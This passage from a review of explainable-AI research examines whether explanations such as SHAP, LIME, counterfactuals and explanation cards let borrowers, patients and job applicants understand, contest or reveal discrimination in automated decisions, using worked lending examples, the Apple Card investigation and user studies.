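| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth, and continuous functions | Trees of limited depth, and functions with bounded slope if the counterfactual's score is also given |
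| Nearest counterfactual | None of these classes | Trees of any depth, and continuous functions |

A nearest counterfactual does well because it rules out every smaller change, but search software rarely guarantees that it has found the nearest one.

SHAP values fail for deep trees because they depend only on the average score and on the scores of cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can assign those cases any scores without changing anyone else's. SHAP fails even for additive models whose curves are deep trees, because it gives each curve's exact height at the applicant's own value but does not show the rest of the curve. Caruana and colleagues, by contrast, let doctors see the whole curve.

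Günther and colleagues also prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for the same classes of model.

These results set a strict standard of certainty. A borrower may have good reason to think that a bank's score has no microscopic ripples, which would let her draw probable conclusions, though not certain ones. The proofs also assume that inputs vary continuously, but many applicants have the same number of missed payments. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still help people debug code or explore data.

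The positive results are also modest, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything at all, even if that information is useless. But a model does not have to be readable, as Rudin would require, for its explanations to be informative. A decision tree with 20 levels can have over a million endpoints, and SHAP values are still informative about it as long as the recipient knows the limit on its depth. Someone therefore has to tell the recipient that limit or provide some other guarantee about how the model behaves.

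### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to provide such guarantees. An explanation card combines an ordinary explanation with facts about how the model behaves on similar inputs, and states in plain language which conclusions the recipient may and may not draw. The lender or developer has to supply this information because the recipient cannot work it out.

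They illustrate the need with a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. She learns that she would have got a loan with $14,000 in the account, so she plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the model will not treat her differently because she is two years older, but a counterfactual guarantees neither.

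The sample card for lending explains a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, an applicant without savings would get the loan if she saved 100 Deutschmarks. Any larger amount would also work, provided she does not open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the decision. The card also describes similar applicants who would receive the same refusal and advice. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative once it comes with a region like this in which it stays valid.

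The condition about the checking account is odd, and a counterfactual alone would have hidden it. A lender using a decision tree can find such conditions by following the branches. With a neural network, the lender would have to show that the model refuses nobody who meets the conditions, and testing a sample of cases cannot prove that.

The medical card explains a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and 53-year-old patients have values around zero. A doctor who infers that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53 could be wrong. In one of the models that Günther and colleagues examined, the predicted risk fell with age while the SHAP values for age rose. The other inputs' SHAP values also changed, because how the model uses a symptom such as chest pain during exercise can depend on the patient's age.

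A small version of this appears in the original loan example. If the refused applicant cleared her debt, the SHAP value for debt would rise from −0.225 to +0.225, a change of 0.45. The value for income would also rise, from −0.125 to −0.075, even though her income stayed the same. Her score would therefore rise by 0.50, and someone who looked only at the debt values would miss a tenth of the increase.

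To guard against this mistake, the card plots the SHAP values for age of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. It then changes the age of each patient in the group, runs the model again, and draws lines marking the smallest and largest changes in predicted risk. If the lines are close together and follow the SHAP values, the doctor can read the plot as a rough guide to how age affects predictions for similar patients. If the lines are far apart, the plot cannot be read this way.

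The lines come from rerunning the model, the remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The lines make the SHAP values almost unnecessary for a doctor who only wants to know how age affects the prediction. The counterfactual card keeps more of the original explanation and is easier for a layperson to follow, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge. They have not yet tested whether either card prevents people from drawing the wrong conclusions.

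## Whether an explanation lets people challenge a decision

An accurate explanation of how a lender's model scored a borrower may not give her grounds for an appeal. Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a decision from both justifying the model's use and seeking recourse. Recourse concerns the next decision, rather than one the institution has already made. Recourse advice assumes that the refusal was sound and that both sides are cooperating. But a borrower who contests a refusal thinks the lender made a mistake, and the lender may prefer that she not find it.

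The refused applicant in the loan example scored 0.30 and would have scored 0.80 with low debt. Suppose the score is the model's estimate of her chance of repaying. If 30 percent of people with a low income and high debt repay, the estimate is right, and the refusal follows from the lender's cutoff of 0.50. If 60 percent of them repay, the score is too low and the lender should have approved the loan. The counterfactual depends only on the model, so it is the same in both cases, and she can learn from it how to get approved but not whether the refusal was a mistake.

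### What makes a refusal wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines mistakes by the decision-maker's own standards. For a loan applicant, y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. Her true details are x, the details in the lender's file are x̃, and the cutoff is τ.

| Decision | The lender approves if | In words |
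|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | y = 1 | She would in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | P(y = 1 given x) > τ | Enough people with her true details repay |
| Actual | model's estimate for x̃ > τ | The model thinks enough people with her recorded details repay |

"Normative" refers here only to the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay, not to whether that aim is just. If 60 percent of people like the applicant repay, refusing her was epistemically incorrect. If 30 percent do, refusing her was epistemically correct, but refusing those who would have repaid was still normatively incorrect. Any lender that uses a cutoff accepts in advance that some of its refusals will be normatively incorrect.

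Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the lender's own aims because they expect most disputes to be settled by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender can hardly dismiss an appeal to its own principles. Their account deliberately leaves out objections to the principles themselves, such as a complaint that the lender's cutoff is too strict or that its data is discriminatory.

### An error somewhere nearby

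They rank the possible grounds for an appeal in four levels, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she would repay | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her details warrant | Incorrect input values, or disagreement between equally good models |
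| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some case close to hers | A counterfactual or an Anchor, plus a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some case close to hers | LIME, plus a sound intuition |

Only the upper two levels give the lender a reason to reverse her refusal, and the standard explanation methods reach only the lower two.

In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a model trained on German credit data refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Most people would expect such similar applications to get the same answer, and would not expect asking for more money to help. LIME also indicated that asking for more would help, with a coefficient of +0.061 for the amount requested. If people's expectations are right, one of the two decisions is wrong. But it could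 be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal should stand.

The example is extreme. The team used a decision tree of unlimited depth and picked the rejected applicant with the closest counterfactual. The tree classified about 68 percent of applicants correctly, while approving everyone in the data would have been correct for about 70 percent.

The argument does not need such a poor model, and the team also makes it with an artificial one. Each applicant has a single input x between 0 and 1, and the true chance of repayment equals x. The model estimates this chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. With a cutoff of 0.50, five applicants would fare as follows:

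| x, the true chance | Model's estimate | Decision | Epistemically correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Yes |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | No |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Yes |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse | No |

The applicants at 0.20 and 0.80 have the same score, and a change of 0.06 would have got either of them approved. Both can fairly complain that the model treats a very similar applicant differently, but the lender wrongly refused only the applicant at 0.80. The complaint from the applicant at 0.20 shows only that the model approves someone similar who should also be refused.

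A LIME explanation proves even less. Around x = 0.60, the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true chance increases. LIME would describe this slope exactly, and an applicant who knew that a higher x should help could conclude that some estimates were wrong. But the model makes the right decision for every applicant with x between 0.50 and 0.70.

Anchors, a method from the team that developed LIME, looks for conditions under which a model almost always makes the same decision. A refused applicant might find that these conditions conflict with her own rule about what is sufficient for approval. Freiesleben and colleagues show that this conflict, too, establishes only that the model makes an error on some case near hers, but their counterexample concerns a person who does not meet the conditions of her own rule. If the applicant did meet them and her rule was correct, the refusal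 would be wrong, but she could work that out from her rule and the refusal alone, without the Anchor.

### Enough to start a review

Many writers expect people to contest decisions by comparing an explanation with what they already believe. Freiesleben and colleagues credit the most detailed version of this idea to Selbst and Barocas's *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), which calls intuition the "unacknowledged bridge" between describing a model and judging it. Selbst and Barocas were dissatisfied with relying on intuition, because people often value machine learning for finding patterns that defy it, and a pattern that looks odd can still predict whether someone will repay a loan. They would therefore also ask how and why the developers built the model as they did.

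The value of an odd pattern depends on what the appeal has to achieve. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision, and require only the former for contestability. The difference of 38 Deutschmarks would easily justify asking a loan officer to look at the file again, but the proofs of Freiesleben and colleagues show why it would not justify granting the loan. An explanation of this kind is therefore nearly useless to a borrower unless the lender offers a genuine review.

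### When equally good models disagree

The first kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues accept as grounds for reversal is predictive multiplicity. Developers make some arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed, and other choices would have produced equally good models. If those models disagree about an applicant, the lender has no good reason to prefer the one that refused her.

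Suppose the lender trains ten such models, and seven refuse the applicant while three approve her. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, seven models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, three are wrong. Whichever it is, at least three in ten are wrong. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{a randomly drawn model is wrong about her})\ \ge\ \min(\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse})$$

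| Models that refuse her | Models that approve her | Lower bound on the chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

This bound describes the lender's procedure before anyone knows which model it will use, not the chance that this particular refusal is wrong. The bound is 0.1 whether nine models refuse her or only one does, but she has a far better argument in the second case, because nine equally good models would have approved her loan. She therefore needs to know how the models split. If seven refuse her and only three approve, the disagreement is a better reason for a person to review her case than for the lender to reverse its decision outright.

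Agreement among the models does not prove a refusal correct either, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake. Ten models may also be too few to reveal disagreement. If one in twenty of the possible models would approve the applicant, a random ten will all refuse her about 60 percent of the time. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a finite sample of models underestimates the bound on average.

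Models can disagree about a loan applicant for two reasons. Their scores may all lie close to the cutoff, say between 0.48 and 0.52, which makes her a borderline case. Or they may range from 0.20 to 0.80, which means the lender's data contain little information about people like her. If the lender reported the scores as well as how many models approved and rejected her, she could tell which reason applied.

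Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that European law already provides some basis for such reports. They read the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems as requiring developers to report accuracy for specific people as well as for whole datasets. They propose that developers retrain a model with different settings and record how much the resulting predictions differ for each person. This method works with any type of model. Deployers would receive the results and could pass cases with conflicting predictions to a human. Freiesleben and colleagues would also inform the affected person, which matters if the deployer does not want to reopen a refusal.

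It is less clear how many people could challenge a decision on this ground. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the number of equally good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, so disagreement may be much milder than worst-case analysis suggests. Developers may also try to remove this ground. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) accepts that a borrower may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, and proposes adjusting models so that they agree more, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. The borrower could then no longer make this argument, even if the decision the models agreed on was wrong.

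### Wrong records

Incorrect input values are the second kind of evidence, and an ordinary counterfactual can help a person find them. Wachter and colleagues point out that the right to correct personal data is hard to use if a person does not know which entries affected the decision, because she might have to check tens of thousands. If the lender tells her that a low income led to the refusal, she knows to check its record of her income.

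Suppose the refused applicant has low debt, but the lender's file wrongly shows high debt. The model would have scored her correct details at 0.80. If the lender tells her that she would have got the loan with low debt, she will spot the error at once. She will probably miss it if the lender instead tells her that she would have got the loan with a high income, which is equally true of the model.

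Huang and Grote illustrate the same problem with the example of a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. The counterfactual explanation she receives may not involve that ratio. They conclude that the bank should simply show applicants their records and ask them to confirm the details.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people their data and letting them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. A loan applicant could then enter her true details and see whether the decision changed. If it did, and she could prove those details, she would have a very strong case, because the lender could contest it only by questioning its own model.

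### Evidence the model never saw

The third kind, overruling evidence, consists of relevant facts that the model did not consider. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A borrower who was refused a loan might bring ten years of rent receipts. Since the model has no input for rent history, the borrower has to argue that the receipts show she is likely to repay, and someone at the bank has to weigh that argument.

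Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that the best possible predictions from more facts lead, on average, to no more normatively incorrect decisions than the best possible predictions from fewer. That is true for a cutoff of 0.50 but not for every cutoff. Suppose a lender requires a repayment chance above 0.80, and 81 of 100 similar applicants would repay. The lender approves all of them and is wrong about 19. New evidence then divides the applicants into two groups of 50, with repayment rates of 78 and 84 percent. The lender now refuses the first group, 39 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, 8 of whom would default, so it is wrong about 47 people.

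The lender still gains from the evidence. Its cutoff of 0.80 implies that a default costs it four times as much as turning away a good customer, so its total cost falls from 76 to 71. The theorem holds if we count costs instead of errors, but it then reassures applicants less, because the costs are the lender's.

It also assumes that the lender gets the extra facts about everyone. In an appeal, the borrower chooses which facts to submit and will leave out unfavourable ones. The lender therefore has reason to question her evidence, but not to refuse to consider it.

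### Letting people question the model

Evidence against a prediction is easier to find when people know what the model relied on. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan patient, Yaojun, for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that the risk would not have been high if he ate meat. The pattern is sensible, since vegan diets often contain little iron and a lack of iron can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so he can argue that he is probably one of the few people the model gets wrong. His diagnosis undermines the prediction, and he can see from the counterfactual that it is relevant. But he needs to know a good deal about diet, iron and his own illness to make the connection.

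Kyle Behm, the job applicant whom employers rejected after a personality test, would have needed a different counterfactual to challenge those decisions, namely that he would have got an interview with a better test result. Even then, he would have had to show that his bipolar disorder explained the result and had no bearing on the job. It might also have been true that he would have got an interview with more work experience. An employer that can choose between these explanations has every reason to give the one about experience. That explanation is also more useful for recourse, because people can gain experience but cannot change a diagnosis. A single explanation will therefore rarely help someone both challenge a decision and get a better one in future.

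Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people try several of their own counterfactuals on the model. Behm could have asked about the test and then his experience, so the employer could not have steered him away from the test. In practice, this is almost the same as the access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. Huang and Grote call it a better use of counterfactual explanations, while Freiesleben and colleagues call it a step beyond explainable AI, so the two papers disagree less about what people need than their titles suggest.

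Queries have to be limited, because someone who could make unlimited queries might reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. This limit makes thorough checking impossible. Each suspect input can matter alone or in combination, so three inputs give seven combinations to test and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers, like the advocates Vredenburgh proposed, to help people choose their questions. They acknowledge that this is costly, that it may help privileged people game the system, and that they have not settled how much cost is tolerable.

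Nobody has yet measured the benefit of these proposals, so it can't be weighed against that drawback. Huang and Grote argue mostly from hypothetical cases, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue mostly from proofs and small demonstrations. Neither paper reports how often people appeal automated decisions or how often they succeed.

An appeal can also fail for reasons that no explanation would fix. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists five kinds of failure and argues that research and regulation concentrate on one of them, opacity. Another is explanation without evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a platform removes a user's content and provides a timestamp but has no appeal procedure.

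If there is a procedure for challenging a decision, its form affects how useful an explanation is. Wachter and colleagues describe several forms it could take under the GDPR. If a human reviewer decides the case afresh and ignores the model, an explanation of the original score does not help. It can help if the reviewer takes the score into account, or if the lender corrects the data and runs the model again.

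### Changing one thing at a time

A borrower who accepts the refusal, or who loses her appeal, may still want to know how to qualify. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines what has to be true for an explanation to help her do so. One assumption is that she can change one input while everything else stays the same. Suppose a lender's model uses income and length of employment, and the lender gives her a true counterfactual, that it would have approved her if she earned a certain amount more. If she takes a better-paid job, her length of employment drops to zero and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise in her present job, both inputs improve, and she may need a smaller raise than the lender stated.

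The lender also has to decide which changes count as small. It may treat an extra $5,000 of income as equal to one more year in a job, while a competitor with different data treats that year as equal to $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different advice, and neither comparison reflects how hard each change would be for her. To learn that, the lender would have to collect more information about her health, family and plans, which she may not want to share.

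Going further in the recommended direction does not always help. A model might rate people who have spent two to four years in their job above those who have spent five. The explanation cards described earlier address this problem by stating the range in which the advice holds. Barocas and colleagues also point out that lenders decide on interest rates as well as approvals, and the cards would not help with this. A lender could tell a borrower how to qualify for an expensive loan without telling her that a different change would have earned her a cheaper one.

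### When the model changes

Recourse takes time, and lenders retrain their models. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that when people act on recourse advice, they can change the data so that the advice no longer works once the model is retrained. Suppose a company screens applicants for programming jobs and finds that skilled programmers tend to be active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It advises rejected applicants to be more active there. Many of them use software that posts trivial updates every day, so activity no longer indicates skill. The company retrains its model, which no longer gives weight to activity, and rejects them again.

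GitHub activity is an effect of skill, while a master's degree in software engineering is partly a cause of it. König and colleagues compared methods that recommend whatever changes the prediction with the least effort with one that recommends only changes that make the applicant better qualified. They tested the methods on several artificial datasets and one on college admissions, and assumed that effects were easier to change than causes. On the admissions data, retraining the model cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed the least-effort advice by nearly 80 percent. Acceptance rates for people who had followed the advice to become better qualified did not change in any of the settings.

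Advice to change a cause of the outcome can also fail. In one constructed example, 55 percent of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the company accepts anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of being qualified. It advises rejected applicants to get a degree, but these applicants find it hard to work independently, and only 18 percent of them are qualified after getting one. If they make up a fifth of the data for the next model, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls to about 43 percent. The new model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who would have been accepted before.

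Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could keep the old model for people who have received advice based on it, or promise by contract to grant the loan if the borrower makes the stated change within a fixed period. Either would protect the refused applicant if she spent two years clearing her debt. A promise would also give the lender a reason to choose its advice carefully, since it would bear the loss if she met the condition and then failed to repay.

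## Whether an explanation can reveal discrimination

A low attribution to a protected trait, such as sex, does not guarantee that a model approves different groups at equal rates, because the model may use a proxy for that trait. A borrower who suspects that a lender refused her because she is a woman might check whether sex has a negative attribution, and a value of zero would seem to show that it played no part. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found that some make a similar inference, treating a low attribution to a protected trait as a guarantee of equal approval rates.

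### A model that ignores sex

Suppose a lender's model does not use sex but does use whether an applicant has recently worked part-time, as 80 percent of women and 30 percent of men have. The lender approves 40 percent of applicants who have worked part-time and 80 percent of those who have not, whatever their sex.

| | Have worked part-time | Have not | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 percent | 20 percent | 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 48 percent |
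| Men | 30 percent | 70 percent | 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 68 percent |

Women's approval rate is 0.71 times men's. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), American anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose the model's score is the approval rate for an applicant's work history, and we calculate SHAP values for work history and sex, filling in unknown inputs from all applicants. Sex gets exactly zero for everyone, because changing an applicant's sex never changes the score. If half the applicants are women, the mean score is 0.58, so anyone who has worked part-time gets 0.40 − 0.58 = −0.18 for work history. These values are faithful because the model ignores sex.

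With conditional averages, a woman who has worked part-time would get −0.05 for sex and −0.13 for work history, because learning that an applicant is a woman lowers the expected score from 0.58 to 0.48. A model that used sex directly could also give her a negative value for sex, so she could not tell from that value whether the model that refused her used sex directly.

Anyone who knows the decisions and the applicants' sex can find the gap between 48 and 68 percent without an explanation. The attribution to the proxy shows where the gap comes from. The average SHAP value for work history is −0.10 among women and +0.10 among men, and the difference of 0.20 accounts for the whole gap. If the model had fifty inputs, an analyst could split each input's SHAP values by sex and find which inputs contribute most to the gap. The borrower cannot do this with her own letter, because it gives −0.18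 for work history and a man with the same history would get the same value.

Repayment data are needed to judge whether the lender is justified in using work history, because neither the gap nor the attribution shows this. If people who have worked part-time default much more often, the lender can argue that it is judging creditworthiness. But if women who have worked part-time repay as often as everyone else, the lender is turning away good customers.

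A model can also use sex and still approve men and women at the same rate. If the lender added 0.10 to every woman's score and subtracted 0.10 from every man's, it would approve 58 percent of each group, and sex would have a SHAP value of +0.10 for women and −0.10 for men. This would be illegal in the United States, where lenders cannot consider sex at all. Deck and colleagues conclude that a low attribution to a protected trait is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal group outcomes. They add that using such a trait is sometimes fairer, for example when a test score predicts college success differently across groups because one group can more easily afford coaching and retakes.

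Someone who compared only approval rates would miss the two adjustments in this second model, because they cancel out. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) makes the same point about medical images, where a small gap between groups in a model's output can hide large, opposing differences in how individual features contribute to it. Attributions can therefore reveal differences that outcome tests miss, but they cannot replace those tests.

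How much the gap matters legally depends on the jurisdiction. In the US, Regulation B no longer imposes liability for disparate impact, but in the EU a neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a disadvantage can amount to indirect discrimination. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post‐hoc explainability methods* (El-Sharif, 2022) summarises an argument that post-hoc methods suit EU law poorly because they are not designed to compare outcomes between groups and cannot show that a model does not discriminate.

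### The Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple then said he had also received far better terms than his wife. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days, but New York's financial regulator opened an investigation.

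The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact. The regulator ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. At its request, the bank also explained its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator, citing factors such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments. Spouses who thought of their finances as shared often had different credit records, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

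Cickovic and Serafino cite the Apple Card as a case in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than similar men, and they say attribution methods struggle to explain this outcome. But the regulator found that similar women and men were treated alike, which undercuts the example.

The bank's individual explanations could clear up a misunderstanding about one couple, but they could not rule out discrimination, because a lender that disadvantaged women through a proxy could give each of them a list of lawful factors. The regression is much stronger evidence, although its result depends on which characteristics the analyst adjusts for. In the part-time example, women and men with the same work history have the same approval rate, so a regression that adjusted for work history would find no difference between the sexes, even though the overall ratio is 0.71.

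The regulator's finding therefore does not rule out that women received lower credit limits on average. The regulator acknowledges that income, assets and credit history are lawful criteria but often reflect past discrimination, and that developers can perpetuate it by training models on old lending data.

The regulator criticised the bank's customer service and transparency. Cardholders had to wait six months to appeal their terms, and the law required the bank to give reasons only for refusals, not for low limits. The regulator thought better explanations could have reduced customers' confusion, but it did not rely on explanations to decide whether the bank had discriminated.

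### How people respond to signs of bias

Employers and lenders often have a person review a model's advice, and hope that an explanation will help the reviewer catch unfair recommendations. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with 600 people recruited online. Each participant read 14 short biographies, each with a model's recommendation, and decided whether the person described was a professor or a teacher. The six wrong recommendations all followed gender stereotypes, labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

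All participants saw the same recommendations. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband". The highlights came from two real models that made the same recommendation for each of the 14 people.

| Words highlighted | Correct decisions | Fairness rating (1 to 5) |
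|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5 percent | Not asked |
| Related to the job | 56.9 percent | 3.53 |
| Associated with gender | 58.0 percent | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. But people who saw gendered words rated the model as much less fair, although it made the same recommendations and errors for every group. They also overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than the job-related group did, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas summary of the study. They were no better at choosing which recommendations to override.

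The gendered highlights nevertheless made errors more equal between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than men professors. With gendered words highlighted, the gap fell to 9.7 points, because participants became more willing to label women as professors and men as teachers, whether or not the labels were correct. Job-related highlights widened the gap. An employer could therefore make a biased model seem fairer by showing job-related words, and its staff would correct fewer of the model's stereotyped mistakes.

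Goyal and colleagues tested direct and proxy bias separately in a lending experiment with 350 people. They took real loan records, assigned each applicant a sex, and trained models that favoured men. One model used sex directly, while another used the applicant's university, which in some cases was a women's college. In every condition, participants saw a model approve 40 percent of women and 60 percent of men.

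Explanations showing how much each input contributed helped people recognise that the model was unfair when it used sex directly, but made no significant difference to how fair they thought it was when it used the university. With both kinds of model, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who saw only the recommendations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's advice instead of challenging it.

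The researchers then told some participants that the model failed the 80 percent test and showed them how strongly each university was associated with women. This information made people more likely to call the proxy model unfair, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal unless they also saw explanations, in which case they approved more women. The explanations became useful once people knew about the gap and what the proxy stood for, but someone first had to discover this by comparing group outcomes.

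Neither experiment used professional recruiters or loan officers, who might know more about proxies in their fields. The lending study also measured accuracy against data in which the researchers had linked being a woman with late repayment. Its finding that explanations made decisions more accurate therefore partly reflects agreement with that built-in bias.

Deck and colleagues found that articles that claim explanations benefit fairness often do not specify which kind of fairness they mean or how explanations would help. They want authors to name the method, the type of fairness, the mechanism and the people who benefit. These details matter because the two experiments show that an explanation can independently change how fair a model seems, how evenly people's errors fall across groups and how often people are right.

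### Less faithful explanations for some groups

An explanation method can treat groups unequally if it describes the model less accurately for some of them. Suppose a simple stand-in model matches a lender's black box for 95 percent of men and 75 percent of women. If 80 percent of applicants are men, the overall match is 91 percent. A lender that checked only this average would not notice that the stand-in is wrong about the black box's output for one woman in four.

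*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) looked for gaps in explanation faithfulness between groups on four common datasets. The gaps reached 7 percent, and faithfulness for disadvantaged groups was up to 21 percent below the average. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compared six explanation methods on three datasets and found that gaps were more likely with complex, non-linear models and with some methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses two measures that a lender could adopt: the largest shortfall of any group from the average, and the average difference between groups.

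Such gaps can arise even when the explanation method does not use sex or race. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studied prose explanations written by language models. The models made errors about particular input values regardless of the person's group, but those values were more common in some groups, so their members received less faithful explanations. The part-time example follows the same pattern, with refusals instead of explanation errors.

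Explanations that look alike across groups do not prove equal treatment either. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) examined models that screen eye images for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The models' sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they caught, varied by 23 percent across ethnic groups. The consistency score for their saliency maps varied by only 0.03. The study calculated that score from correctly classified images, so it left out the patients most affected by the disparity, those whose disease the models had missed.

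*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that researchers should study the fairness of explanations separately from the fairness of predictions. A lender can test for both kinds of unfairness only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. The loan data that Goyal and colleagues used did not record sex, so they had to add it.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

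The studies so far assume that whoever produces the explanation wants it to be accurate. But a lender facing a discrimination complaint has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to contest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider post-hoc explanations useful in cooperative settings, such as when a company develops a skin cancer tool with doctors, but pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones, such as when a bank has refused a customer a loan.

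Their argument starts from the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Each method describes some property of the model, such as its slope near the applicant or the applicant's distance from a different outcome, and no property is the uniquely correct one to report. The lender can therefore choose among several defensible explanations, and it controls four things that affect the result:

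- **The method.** Four methods gave markedly different attributions for one person's predicted income, though all of them explained the same model. One SHAP variant gave the first input a large share, while a counterfactual-based method ranked the ninth input highest.
- **Its settings.** A lender can vary LIME's weights or the distance measure for counterfactuals. On German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.
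- **The model.** On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ substantially even for a patient about whom they agreed.
- **The comparison data.** In a constructed example with two groups of people, changing whom SHAP compared a person with moved almost the entire attribution from one input to another.

Many of these explanations can be true at once, because the methods measure different things. Bordt and colleagues are concerned that the lender decides which of those things the borrower learns. Researchers have also shown that a company can deliberately make a discriminatory model's explanations look harmless.

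A regulator could limit the lender's discretion by fixing the method, settings and comparison group in advance. Regulation B's commentary is less strict and lets lenders choose between two comparison groups. A stricter rule would make letters from different lenders easier to compare. But the lender would still choose the model, and a standard SHAP calculation would still give sex a value of zero in the part-time example.

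### How many letters borrowers would need to compare

Borrowers might try to check a lender's explanations by pooling their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many letters they would need. The paper treats a local explanation as a simple rule and the region around the applicant where the rule is supposed to hold. A letter might say that, among people with similar incomes, the model refuses anyone who owes more than €5,000. Other borrowers in that region can check whether the rule correctly predicts the decisions they received.

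Write f for the model, R for the region around applicant x, and g for the rule that the lender gives her. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g(x')\ne f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R\bigr]$$

An auditor wants to estimate how many applicants received an explanation whose error exceeds a tolerable level. The auditor sees only a random sample of applicants, with their decisions and explanations, and cannot run the model on new cases.

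Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population covered by the smallest region. For any auditing procedure, there are models and explanations for which a smaller sample gives a bad estimate at least a third of the time. If each region covers one applicant in a million, only about one in a hundred of 10,000 pooled letters would share a region with another letter. The rest could contain almost any claim about how the model treats similar people without the group finding a contradiction.

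The region an explanation covers can be very small. In an artificial example with d inputs, a linear explanation for certain applicants either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 inputs, that upper limit on coverage is less than one person in a billion.

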